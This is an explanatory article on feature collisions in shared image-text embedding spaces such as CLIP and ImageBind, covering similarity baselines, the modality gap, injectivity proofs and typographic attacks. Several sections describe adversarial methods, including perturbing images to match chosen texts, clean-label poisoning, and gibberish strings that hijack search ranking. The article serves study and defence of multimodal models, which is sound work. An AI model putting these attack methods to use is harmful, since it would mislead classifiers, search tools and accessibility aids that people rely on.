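# Feature collisions between images and text in shared representations

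## What a shared representation is and what counts as a collision

A shared representation is a single vector space that holds inputs of several kinds, or modalities, such as images, text and sound. A photo of a dog is a grid of pixel values and the words "a photo of a dog" are a string of characters, but in a shared representation each becomes a vector, a list of numbers of the same length, and the two vectors point in broadly similar directions. Software can then search photos with words, sort them under labels it never trained on, or generate a picture from a sound. These uses all rely on nearby vectors having similar meanings. A feature collision occurs when two inputs with different meanings land so close together that a system using their vectors treats one as the other.

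### Encoders, embeddings and contrastive training

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into a vector, and the vector is that input's embedding. Each modality has its own encoder. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. If both vectors have length 1, the formula reduces to multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products.

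OpenAI's CLIP is the standard example. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder on them together. Each training step computes the similarity of every image to every text in a batch of $N$ pairs. $N$ of those combinations are real pairs and the other $N^2-N$ are wrong. Their batch size of 32,768 gives more than a billion wrong combinations per step. Training adjusts both encoders to move the real pairs together and the wrong ones apart, which is why the method is called contrastive training.

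For an image with embedding $q_i$ and its matching text with embedding $k_i$, the quantity that training minimises is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_i/\tau)}{\exp(q_i \cdot k_i/\tau) + \sum_{j \neq i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\tau)}$$

where the $k_j$ are the other texts in the batch and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. A mirror-image term does the same for each text against all the images.

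Adding the same constant to every similarity does not change $L$, so a real pair has to be more similar than the mismatched pairs in its batch but does not have to reach any particular similarity. Real pairs can therefore end up far apart. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) measured an average cosine similarity of only about 0.29 between photos and their correct labels in one widely used model. This average, the matched-pair similarity, is the baseline for judging whether two embeddings are suspiciously close. The formula also does not directly constrain inputs that never appeared in training.

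The model in that measurement was ImageBind, from Meta, which extends the approach to six modalities: images (including video), text, audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023), in *ImageBind*, had no collection in which all six occur together, and they did not need one. They took ready-made image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, froze them, and trained the remaining encoders to place each input near the image that accompanied it. Audio and text then lined up with each other although no training pair contained both. On a benchmark of sound clips in 50 classes, ImageBind picked the right text label 66.9% of the time, against under 3% for guessing. So some of the closeness in such a space is a by-product that nobody trained for directly. (The alignment is also looser than talk of a "common space" suggests,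 since image and text embeddings tend to keep to separate clusters, the so-called modality gap.)

### Labelling a photo against three texts

Zero-shot classification means labelling an input by finding the label text whose embedding is closest, with no training on those labels. The user writes one text per class, the text encoder embeds each text, and the image encoder embeds the photo. The classifier then computes the cosine similarity between the photo's embedding and each text's embedding, divides by the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

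This invented example uses embeddings of three numbers each, whereas ImageBind's have 1,024. Photos A and B both show a dog. Photo A's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and photo B's is (0.64, 0.48, 0.6).

| Label text | Embedding | Similarity to photo A | Similarity to photo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| a photo of a cat | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| a photo of a car | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.60 |

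For photo A and the dog text, the sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. With a temperature of 0.1, the three similarities become probabilities of about 96% for dog, 4% for cat and almost 0% for car. The decision margin is the score of the correct label minus that of the highest-scoring other label, which here is 0.96 − 0.64 = 0.32. For photo B, the margin is about −0.10 and the classifier labels it "cat".

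The probabilities are somewhat suspect, because such a classifier can give a confident answer based on a very small difference in angle. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature during training, with a floor of 0.01. At that floor, a label that leads its rival by 0.02 in similarity gets more than seven times the rival's probability.

The wording of the labels is also part of the classifier. Radford and colleagues found that using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photos in 1,000 classes. They attributed this partly to single words being rare as captions. Bare names can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the text encoder cannot distinguish them from the word "crane" alone.

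### Exact, near and decision-relevant collisions

A decision-relevant collision is a pair of inputs with different meanings that a given downstream system treats alike, however close their embeddings are. Photo B and the text "a photo of a cat" form one. Whether two inputs collide in this sense depends on the system. Without "cat" in the list of labels, the system classifies photo B as a dog again, by 0.77 to 0.60. A filter that only separates animals from vehicles would handle photo B correctly even with all three labels.

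A near collision occurs when two inputs with different meanings have embeddings at least as close as those of inputs that truly match. The criterion depends only on geometry. If matched pairs in the toy space have a similarity of 0.96, photo B and the cat text, at 0.87, are not a near collision, even though the label is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues altered photos until ImageBind's zero-shot classifier gave a label they had chosen, and stopped each run once it did. The classifier gave the chosen label to 98% of the altered photos, although their average similarity to that label was only 0.26, below the 0.29 for correctly matched pairs. When the experimenters fed the same embeddings to an image generator, none of the resulting pictures had the chosen label as its top classification. When they let the search run longer, similarity rose to 0.37 and 38% of the generated pictures matched the chosen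 label. The classifier failed at a similarity that had little effect on image generation, so a similarity threshold that protects one system may be useless for another.

An exact collision is two different inputs with identical embeddings. Such pairs must exist because there are more possible inputs than embeddings. ImageBind, for example, maps a picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, to an embedding of 1,024 numbers (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024, *Unaligning Everything*). At 8 bits per input number and 32 bits per output number, there are $2^{1{,}204{,}224}$ possible pictures and at most $2^{32{,}768}$ possible embeddings. But nearly all of those pictures are visual noise, and counting does not show that any two meaningful photos share an embedding. For someone judging a deployed system, the practical concern is near and decision-relevant collisions.

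### Intended sharing, accidents and constructions

A photo of a dog and the word "dog" have similar embeddings because the model was trained to place inputs with the same meaning close together. A collision occurs only when the embeddings are similar but the meanings differ, so every count of collisions depends on somebody's judgement of which inputs mean the same thing.

Accidental collisions occur among ordinary, unaltered inputs. The best CLIP model ranked the correct ImageNet label first for 76.2% of photos and in the top five for 95%. For nearly a fifth of the photos, the correct label was in the top five but the text for a wrong label was closer to the photo. Some of these errors are between classes that a person might also confuse.

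An attacker constructs a collision by altering an input, or creating one from scratch, until its embedding reaches a chosen target. The target may be the embedding of one particular text, or a point close to the embeddings of many unrelated inputs, which makes the input a hub. Researchers usually set a perturbation limit, the largest change allowed to any one pixel. A limit of 16/255 lets each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255, change by at most 16. They also state what access the attacker has. In the white-box case, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to move the embedding in a desired direction. In the black-box case, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, as with a commercial service.

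A large random sample of ordinary photos gives a fair estimate of how often accidental collisions occur in similar photos. It can't do this for constructed collisions, because an attacker searches for exactly the inputs that a random sample misses. Salman and colleagues similarly note that even the largest benchmark dataset covers the input space very sparsely.

### Why one wrong embedding misleads several systems

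Many systems built on these models work in two stages. An encoder $\theta$ turns the input $x$ into an embedding, $\theta(x) = e$, and a separate component $\phi$ turns the embedding into a result, $\phi(e) = y$. In classification, $\phi$ picks the nearest label, and in search it picks the nearest stored item. In captioning, $\phi$ generates text from $e$, and in image generation it generates an image.

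The component $\phi$ receives information about the original input only through $e$. If $\theta(x) = \theta(x')$, then $\phi(\theta(x)) = \phi(\theta(x'))$ for every possible $\phi$, so retraining the classifier or replacing the caption generator cannot separate two inputs that collide exactly. Separating them requires changing the encoder or adding a component that also takes the raw input. The guarantee is weaker for near collisions, because a sufficiently sensitive $\phi$ may still produce different outputs for the two inputs. The gap between classification and generation in the ImageBind experiment shows how much this sensitivity can vary.

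Zhang and colleagues tested whether collisions built without reference to any downstream task would still affect such tasks. They had white-box access to ImageBind and limited their changes to 16/255. Zero-shot classification gave the attacker's label for every altered photo. An image generator working from the altered embeddings produced pictures that an independent classifier assigned to the attacker's label 64% of the time. The same generator produced a picture of the right thing only 42% of the time when it worked from the embeddings of unaltered photos. The generator was evidently poor to begin with, and the altered embeddings gave it a clearer signal than the unaltered ones. The researchers also altered thermal images of street scenes so that their embeddings would match the text "A criminal with a gun", then had a language model describe the images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged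 about two thirds of these descriptions unsafe, compared with none for the original images.

Errors can also spread between models because developers reuse each other's components. Girdhar and colleagues successfully fed ImageBind's audio embeddings to an existing image generator designed for CLIP embeddings, so a bad audio embedding can reach a component that wasn't designed for audio. ImageBind took its encoders from OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-text pairs. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that LAION-2B was filtered using OpenAI's CLIP, so CLIP's scores helped decide what OpenCLIP learned from. This makes inherited errors plausible, though it doesn't show that any particular collision was inherited.

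### Where the term comes from

The phrase "feature collision" is older than the concern with shared spaces, and it has meant two different things. In 2018 it named a way of poisoning training data, that is, of planting examples that make the trained model err. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, started from a target photo $t$ that the attacker wants misclassified and a harmless base photo $b$ from another class. They then computed a poison

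$$p = \arg\min_x \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

where $f$ gives the network's internal features just before its final layer. The first term pulls the poison onto the target in feature space, and the second keeps it looking like the base photo, so that a human labeller gives it the base photo's label. When the model trains on the poison it learns to put that region of feature space in the base class, and the untouched target goes along with it. With only the final layer retrained, on a task of telling dogs from fish, one poison was enough in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2% on average. Shafahi and colleagues are frank that the task was favourable: the layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it was bound to fit the poison. When they retrained the whole network they needed about 50 poisons for success rates of up to 60%. In work on poisoning the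 phrase has kept this sense, and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey, lists feature collision as a category of attack.

The wider sense dates from 2019, when Li, Zhang and Malik, in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, borrowed "collision" from hashing, where it means two inputs with the same hash. They dropped the requirement that the colliding input resemble some base photo and asked only that its features match the target's. They also identified one cause, an activation function called ReLU that many networks use. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so −0.1 and −50 both become 0. If a change to the input only makes negative values more or less negative, that layer's output stays the same, and so does the output of every later layer. In a small network for handwritten digits, Li and colleagues found a region of images that were plainly not sevens and drew 2,000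 samples from it. The network classified every one as a 7 with full confidence. More training data would not generally remove such regions, because they come from the activation function rather than the particular weights.

A later paper, *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks* (2022), moves from approximate matches to identical ones. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) examines how many collisions simple binary networks have and whether a search can find them. The algorithm in *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) constructs a pair directly. It gives two inputs opposite signs on a first block of coordinates, so that they differ by a set amount, and then chooses identical signs for the rest to bring both towards the same output. These networks are far simpler than CLIP, and the results don't directly apply to it.

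Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) described text collisions as the "inverse" of adversarial examples in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*. An adversarial example is a barely changed input that gets a different output, whereas their collisions were unrelated texts that got the same output. With white-box access, they generated word strings, often gibberish, that a model classified as paraphrases of a given question with 97% confidence on average. Inserting such strings into irrelevant documents moved the documents' median search rank from 1,000 to around 10.

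This earlier work stayed within one modality, and Song and colleagues had to build each collision against a model for a particular task. The cross-modal work that began in 2023 attacked the embedding itself and took its targets from other modalities. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility tool that reads out descriptions of images. The tool accepts no text, but an attacker can pick any sentence, build an image whose embedding matches the sentence's, and have the tool describe the image to match that sentence.

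## Measuring how close two inputs are

A cosine similarity of 0.20 between a photo and an unrelated sentence can indicate a collision in one encoder but be normal in another. To interpret the score, an evaluator needs to know how the same encoder scores matching and unrelated pairs.

### Matched and mismatched pairs

Zhang and colleagues define an encoder's alignment on a set $D$ of pairs as the mean similarity over those pairs:

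$$\text{align}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \cos\left(\theta^{(m)}(x),\, \theta^{(\bar m)}(y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is an input in one modality, such as a photo, and $y$ is an input in another, such as a label. The encoders for the two modalities are $\theta^{(m)}$ and $\theta^{(\bar m)}$. The formula gives the similarity of matched pairs if every photo comes with its own label, or of unrelated inputs if the evaluator shuffles the labels first.

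The researchers did both calculations on small samples, mostly of 100 pairs. Besides ImageBind, they tested AudioCLIP, an open model that adds sound to CLIP, and Titan, a commercial embedding model from Amazon.

| Encoder | Kind of pair | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | photo and label | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| ImageBind | sound and caption | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| ImageBind | sound and label | 0.11 | 0.01 |
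| ImageBind | thermal image and label | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| AudioCLIP | photo and label | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Titan | photo and label | 0.47 | not reported |

Raw scores are therefore not comparable across encoders. A similarity of 0.20 between a photo and a label is above the average for matched pairs on AudioCLIP but less than half the average on Titan. The baseline also depends on the types of input within a single encoder. On ImageBind, 0.20 is high for a sound and a label but mediocre for a photo and a label.

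One simple remedy is to express a score $s$ as a position between the two baselines:

$$r = \frac{s - a_{\text{mismatched}}}{a_{\text{matched}} - a_{\text{mismatched}}}$$

An $r$ of 0 is typical of unrelated inputs, and 1 is typical of matching ones. For a photo and a label with a similarity of 0.20, $r$ is about 0.56 on ImageBind and 1.7 on AudioCLIP. If the two have different meanings, they are a near collision on AudioCLIP but not on ImageBind. The published figures for Titan don't include a mismatched baseline, so $r$ can't be calculated from them. Whether Titan's matched average of 0.47 is high depends on how unrelated pairs score, which could be 0.1 or 0.4.

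The averages also don't show how much scores vary. For photos and labels on ImageBind, the standard deviation is about 0.05 for both matched and mismatched pairs, so the two averages are about four standard deviations apart. If mismatched scores followed a bell curve, about one in 30,000 would exceed the matched average. That would rarely cause errors in a classifier with a few labels, but a search index that compares each query with a million unrelated items would find a few dozen that score above the matched average. The true number could be very different, because a sample of 100 pairs contains almost no information about extreme scores. Assessing a large index therefore requires looking at the highest mismatched scores on its own data, as well as the average.

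With thermal images, even the averages differ by only 0.02, which is no more than the spread of the scores, so a single score is nearly useless as evidence. ImageBind chose the right label for 68% of these images when the only options were "Person" and "Street".

### How far ordinary changes move an embedding

A second baseline is how much an embedding moves when an input changes but its meaning does not. Zhang and colleagues compressed, blurred, shifted, recoloured, mirrored and tilted 100 ordinary photos and compared each result with the original. On ImageBind, the average similarity was 0.88. Mirroring changed the embedding least (similarity 0.97) and blurring changed it most (0.75).

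In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found much smaller shifts in the embeddings of a more recent encoder, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. They took pictures paired with questions, altered either the picture or the wording of the question, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the original embedding. Altering the picture moved the embedding by 0.012 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Rewording the question without changing its meaning moved it by 0.056, nearly five times as far. The two studies altered their pictures in different ways, so the figures do not show that Qwen's encoder is steadier than ImageBind.

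These figures help when an evaluator has both a suspicious picture and its original. On Qwen's encoder, a shift of 0.05 in a picture that looks unchanged is more than five standard deviations from the average and is worth checking. The same shift would be normal for a reworded question.

An encoder whose embeddings stay steady under ordinary changes to the input may still be easy to attack, because an attacker looks for unusual changes that move the embedding far. It may also fail to separate different things. In one of Ta and colleagues' examples, a model shown a picture of a bag answered "pouch" every time they sampled it. It gave other answers, including "bag", only after they altered the picture.

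### The modality gap

A similarity threshold that works for photos and captions does not work for pairs of photos, because of the modality gap between the image cluster and the text cluster. In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang plot the similarities for CLIP and two later models, SigLIP and SigLIP2. In all three, images are much more similar to each other than to texts. If a search over both photos and documents ranks results by raw similarity, a photo used as a query may rank unrelated photos above a document that describes it exactly.

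SigLIP2's similarities have almost the same distribution as SigLIP's, even though SigLIP2's training includes an objective that compares images with images. This suggests that a lack of such training doesn't explain the distribution.

High similarity between two photos of different things is also weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. On a simple collection of dog and cat photos, CLIP scored 99.3 for retrieval when the query was a text and 87.1 when it was another photo (mean average precision, out of 100). Earlier researchers had blamed CLIP's training for the lower figure, but when Herzog and Wang repeated the photo-query test with DINOv2, an image model trained without text, it scored only 81.8. They argue that the task is ambiguous. A dog photo and a cat photo may have a lot in common apart from the animal, and a query photo, unlike a text such as "a photo of a dog", does not specify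 which aspect matters.

### Decision margins

A zero-shot classifier's decision depends on the differences between label scores, not on their overall level. Suppose that a photo of a dog has a similarity of 0.29 to the dog label and 0.24 to the cat label. CLIP-style classifiers commonly multiply similarities by 100 before applying the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The odds of dog against cat are then

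$$\frac{p_{\text{dog}}}{p_{\text{cat}}} = \frac{e^{100 \times 0.29}}{e^{100 \times 0.24}} = e^{5} \approx 148$$

With only these two labels, the classifier assigns "dog" a probability of 99.3%. It would assign the same probability if the similarities were 0.15 and 0.10, or 0.96 and 0.91.

The decision margin here is 0.05, about one standard deviation of ImageBind's scores for photos and labels, so the near-certainty comes mostly from the multiplier. With a multiplier of 10, the odds would be about 1.6 to 1, and the classifier would still choose the dog label. The probability also depends on the number of labels. If the dog label scores 0.05 higher than each of 999 other labels, its probability is only about 13%, because the small probabilities of the other labels add up.

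A photo is misclassified when its similarity to a wrong label exceeds its similarity to the right one, even by a little. ImageBind could therefore misclassify altered photos at similarities below the average for matched pairs. An evaluator should record this margin in units of similarity and compare it with the shifts that ordinary changes to the input cause.

### Why closing the gap can crowd predictions onto a few labels

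If images and texts sit in separate clusters, moving the clusters together looks like an obvious improvement. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, showed why this can make a classifier worse. They start from the gap vector $g$, which is the average image embedding $\bar x$ minus the average text embedding $\bar t$:

$$g = \bar x - \bar t$$

The squared length of $g$ measures the size of the gap. The simplest correction replaces each image embedding $x$ with $x - \alpha g$ and each text embedding $t$ with $t + \alpha g$, then rescales them all to length 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the average image embedding and the average text embedding coincide before the rescaling.

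To see the effect on a label $c$ with text embedding $t_c$, multiply out the new score, again before rescaling:

$$(x - \alpha g)\cdot(t_c + \alpha g) = x \cdot t_c + \alpha\, x \cdot g - \alpha\, g \cdot t_c - \alpha^2 \|g\|^2$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every label, so they cannot change which label scores highest. The third term differs between labels and adds $\alpha b_c$ to the score of label $c$, where $b_c = -g \cdot t_c$, whatever the photo shows. The definition of $g$ implies that this gain is largest for labels whose embeddings are most similar to the average text relative to their similarity to the average image.

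In the dog example, suppose $b_c$ is 0.30 for the dog label and 0.42 for the cat label. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the dog label gains 0.15 and the cat label gains 0.21. The dog label's lead of 0.05 becomes a deficit of 0.01, and the classifier now predicts "cat". The same happens to every dog photo for which the dog label led the cat label by less than 0.06. In general, a correct prediction switches to a rival label when the rival's extra gain exceeds the original margin.

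Sato and colleagues tested this with CLIP on ten datasets, including everyday objects, textures, satellite images, aircraft, flowers and food. As they strengthened the correction, the gap shrank steadily. Accuracy rose slightly at first and then fell, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it was on average 15.1 percentage points below the uncorrected model's. At the least accurate settings, CLIP mislabeled 33,804 photos that it had originally classified correctly. On average across the datasets, five labels accounted for 67% of these errors.

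They call this prediction-level hubness. The hubs are labels that receive too many predictions, rather than inputs whose embeddings are close to many others. They measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all labels receive the same number of photos and near 1 when a few labels receive almost all of them. For the simple correction, higher Gini values were associated with lower accuracy on all ten datasets.

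The evidence that $b_c$ causes the crowding is fairly strong. Labels with a higher $b_c$ were predicted more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. Subtracting $\alpha b_c$ from each label's score reduced crowding on every dataset and, in most cases, recovered some of the lost accuracy. Larger versions of CLIP had the same problem. The largest lost 10.5 points on average and 22 on ImageNet. Longer label descriptions did not prevent the problem in a check on one dataset. A scoring rule that penalises labels close to many photos roughly halved the average loss, to 7.4 points.

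These results do not show that a small gap is harmful in itself. CLIPRefine, which closes the gap through further training, mostly kept or improved accuracy. The derivation applies only to the simple shift. For CLIPRefine, the researchers found only a correlation between crowding and errors. They limit their claims to zero-shot classification and say that closing the gap may well help search.

Average image-text closeness improved while thousands of unaltered photos became decision-relevant collisions. A developer who changes how a system processes embeddings should count how often the system predicts each label before and after the change, and compare both counts with the true frequencies, because even a perfect classifier gives uneven counts on uneven data. Caltech101, one of the ten datasets, is uneven, and CLIPRefine raised both accuracy and the Gini coefficient on it.

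### Exact collisions and what a proof for text covers

In principle, a tester can detect an exact collision between two images from similarity scores alone. Herzog and Wang point out that one can recover an embedding of $d$ numbers from its similarities to $d$ texts by solving $d$ linear equations. If the text embeddings are linearly independent, two images with the same similarity to each text must have the same embedding. Herzog and Wang require only that the text embeddings differ, which is not enough. For ImageBind, the test needs 1,024 texts, so even identical scores on all 1,000 ImageNet labels would not prove an exact collision.

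*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact collisions almost never occur in text-only language models. The proof concerns the vector that a model computes at the last token (a word or part of a word) of a prompt. With probability one, the function from prompts to these vectors is injective, meaning that different prompts always have different vectors.

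The theorem applies to decoder-only Transformers, the standard design for language models, in which each position depends only on the text up to that point. Each block must have at least one attention head, which passes information between positions, and the vocabulary and maximum prompt length must be finite. The model's components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out functions with a sharp corner, such as ReLU. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

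The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide. They then show that gradient descent cannot map a region of positive volume into a set with no volume, so the result still holds after training. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets of measure zero also has measure zero, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

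Someone can still build a collision by hand. If two tokens have exactly the same initial vector, swapping one for the other changes nothing.

The researchers also searched for collisions in existing models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code and compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs, counting any distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision. They found none in six language models. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model by their count, and they again found no collisions. Compressing the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either.

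The result does not hold for images with continuous pixel values. The argument fails because there are uncountably many pairs of images, and uncountably many sets of measure zero can together cover the whole space. The conclusion is also false, because a continuous function from 150,528 numbers to 1,024 numbers must give some different inputs the same output.

Digital photos have whole-number pixel values, so there are finitely many of them, and a similar proof might work for some image encoders. Nikolaou and colleagues leave multimodal and vision Transformers as an open problem. Such a proof would assume exact arithmetic, but computers round embeddings to a fixed number of bits, so some pictures must still share an embedding. Rounding also weakens the result for text, because with a long enough prompt limit there are more prompts than storable vectors.

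The theorem guarantees a distance above zero but no minimum distance, so it does not rule out near collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. A distance of 0.62 rules out an exact collision, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart typical prompts are. The theorem also concerns the vectors themselves, whereas cosine similarity ignores their lengths, so two different vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1.

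Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, met this problem in practice when they tried to recover ten-token prompts from the internal vectors of GPT-2, a small language model that meets the theorem's conditions. Their standard search recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly. Most failures involved common function words, whose vectors lie in crowded regions. A wider search raised the figure to 97.5%, and Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovered every prompt in a comparison on 100 of them. The vectors therefore contained the necessary information, but a reasonable method could still confuse vectors that were close together.

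### How hard exact collisions are to find

The theory of collision resistance studies how hard it is to find collisions in functions that have them. Cryptographic hash functions rely on this difficulty. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) considers a single-layer network that multiplies a vector $x$ of +1s and −1s by a random matrix $A$ and applies an activation function that outputs +1 or −1. Reversing the usual roles, $x$ stands for the network's weights and $A$ for the data, so a collision is two different sets of weights that agree on the label of every data point. When the activation alternates periodically between +1 and −1, the calculations suggest a range of settings in which collisions exist but efficient algorithms probably cannot find them. Part of the argument uses methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous.

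*Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) treats $x$ as the input and proves a narrower result. The matrix is again random, the inputs and outputs are again +1s and −1s, and there are fewer outputs than inputs, so collisions must exist. Each output uses an activation that changes sign at an odd number of random thresholds. The proof covers only online algorithms, which fix the input one coordinate at a time without seeing what comes later. If there are enough thresholds and they are spread widely enough, any such algorithm has an exponentially small chance of finding two colliding inputs that differ substantially. Known methods appear to find collisions efficiently when the activation is the plain sign function.

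Neither result extends to CLIP, which has many layers, trained weights and an activation that does not oscillate. The 2026 paper also excludes continuous inputs, because they make collisions in its network trivial to find. If $A$ has fewer rows than columns, some non-zero vector $v$ satisfies $Av = 0$, and basic linear algebra is enough to find it. Then $A(x+v) = Ax$ for every input $x$, so $x$ and $x+v$ collide.

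## Collisions that occur without an attacker's optimisation

A tester can find two inputs that a trained encoder confuses by searching a collection of ordinary photos and captions, without using gradients or altering pixels. The tester also needs an independent way to tell which of the pairs the encoder places close together differ in meaning. Researchers have found such collisions in photos that contain writing, in pairs of photos that differ in a visible detail, and in pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order.

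### Written words and the things they name

Many pictures on the web contain words that also appear in their captions, such as the name on a shop sign or a book cover. An encoder that recognises these words can match a picture to its caption without recognising anything else in the image, and CLIP's training rewards any feature that helps with matching.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh et al. (2021) found single units in CLIP that respond to one concept in several forms. One unit responds to both pictures of Spider-Man and the word "spider". OpenAI warned at the time that this ability to generalise between literal and iconic forms could be a weakness as well as a strength.

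When embeddings have length 1, their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose one entry is 0.5 for a photo of a spider, 0.5 for a photo of a card with "spider" written on it, and 0.6 for the label text "spider". This entry adds 0.30 to the label's similarity with either photo, and the total doesn't show whether that contribution came from an animal or a card.

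In the best-known examples, reported by The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza because the picture contained the word "pizza". It also classified a poodle as a piggy bank because the picture contained several dollar signs. Researchers call these typographic attacks, but the same error can happen by accident, for example when a delivery van has "fresh fish" painted on its side.

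The error depends partly on the labels. Neither "apple" nor "iPod" fully describes an apple with a note on it, and users who tried more descriptive labels soon after the 2021 article saw far fewer errors. The embedding therefore contained more information than can be seen from a choice between two words, so the collision is decision-relevant rather than exact.

It is less clear whether the encoder responds to the word's meaning or its appearance. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) built a dataset to separate the two, using synonyms, which look different but share a meaning, and paronyms, which look similar but differ in meaning. A tester can apply the same idea to a photo of a table. Meaning matters if adding a note with the word "couch" pulls the photo towards the label "sofa", and spelling matters if a note with the word "sofa" pulls it towards "soda".

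### Test sets of objects with misleading notes

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photos of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" next to a clock. The photos cover 660 objects and 206 words. For each photo, the researchers made a clean copy by painting over the writing in the note's colour, and a second copy with the word typed back in. The encoder chooses between the object's label and the written word, so random guessing would score 50%.

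Across 99 encoders, the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The researchers also gave the same two-way choice, as a written question, to language models that accept images. This table shows a selection of the results, in percent correct:

| Model | Clean | Handwritten | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14 (OpenAI) | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
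| CLIP ViT-bigG-14 (LAION-2B) | 99.4 | 70.9 | 58.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

The photos with and without handwriting show the same scenes, so the handwriting must be responsible for the difference. Both OpenAI encoders did worse than guessing on the photos with handwriting, so the note usually influenced their predictions more than the object did.

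The LLaVA models all use the ViT-L-14-336 encoder from the second row. The largest still scored 85%, so the encoder's output must contain good evidence of the object. But LLaVA receives a separate vector for each patch of the photo, whereas zero-shot classification uses a single embedding for the whole photo. LLaVA's score therefore doesn't show that a better classifier could recover the object from the single embedding.

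Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B-16 encoders trained on different collections. Accuracy on the handwritten notes was 88.7% for the encoder trained on an unfiltered web collection, and 71.2% for the one trained on the part of that collection that passed a filter based on CLIP's similarity scores. The drop fits the concern that *Parrot Captions* raised about LAION-2B, since CLIP gives high scores to pictures whose captions repeat the visible text. But filtering also changes the data in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

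Typed words are a convenient but imperfect substitute for handwriting. On average, about 95% of the handwritten notes that misled an encoder also misled it when typed, although typing produced more errors overall. For the language models, the overlap was only about 62%. Typed tests give roughly the right error rate for these models, but the errors often occur on different photos.

In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to add realistic writing to photos from 100 ImageNet classes. Each piece of writing named a wrong class. Five sizes of CLIP trained on LAION-2B named the object correctly in 55% to 62% of these photos and gave the written word instead in 31% to 37%. On unedited photos of the same classes, their accuracy is roughly 75% to 85%. The largest model was the most accurate,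 but the second largest was among the most easily misled, so larger models were not consistently more robust. On an older set of 180 photos, two of the five models chose the written word more often than the object.

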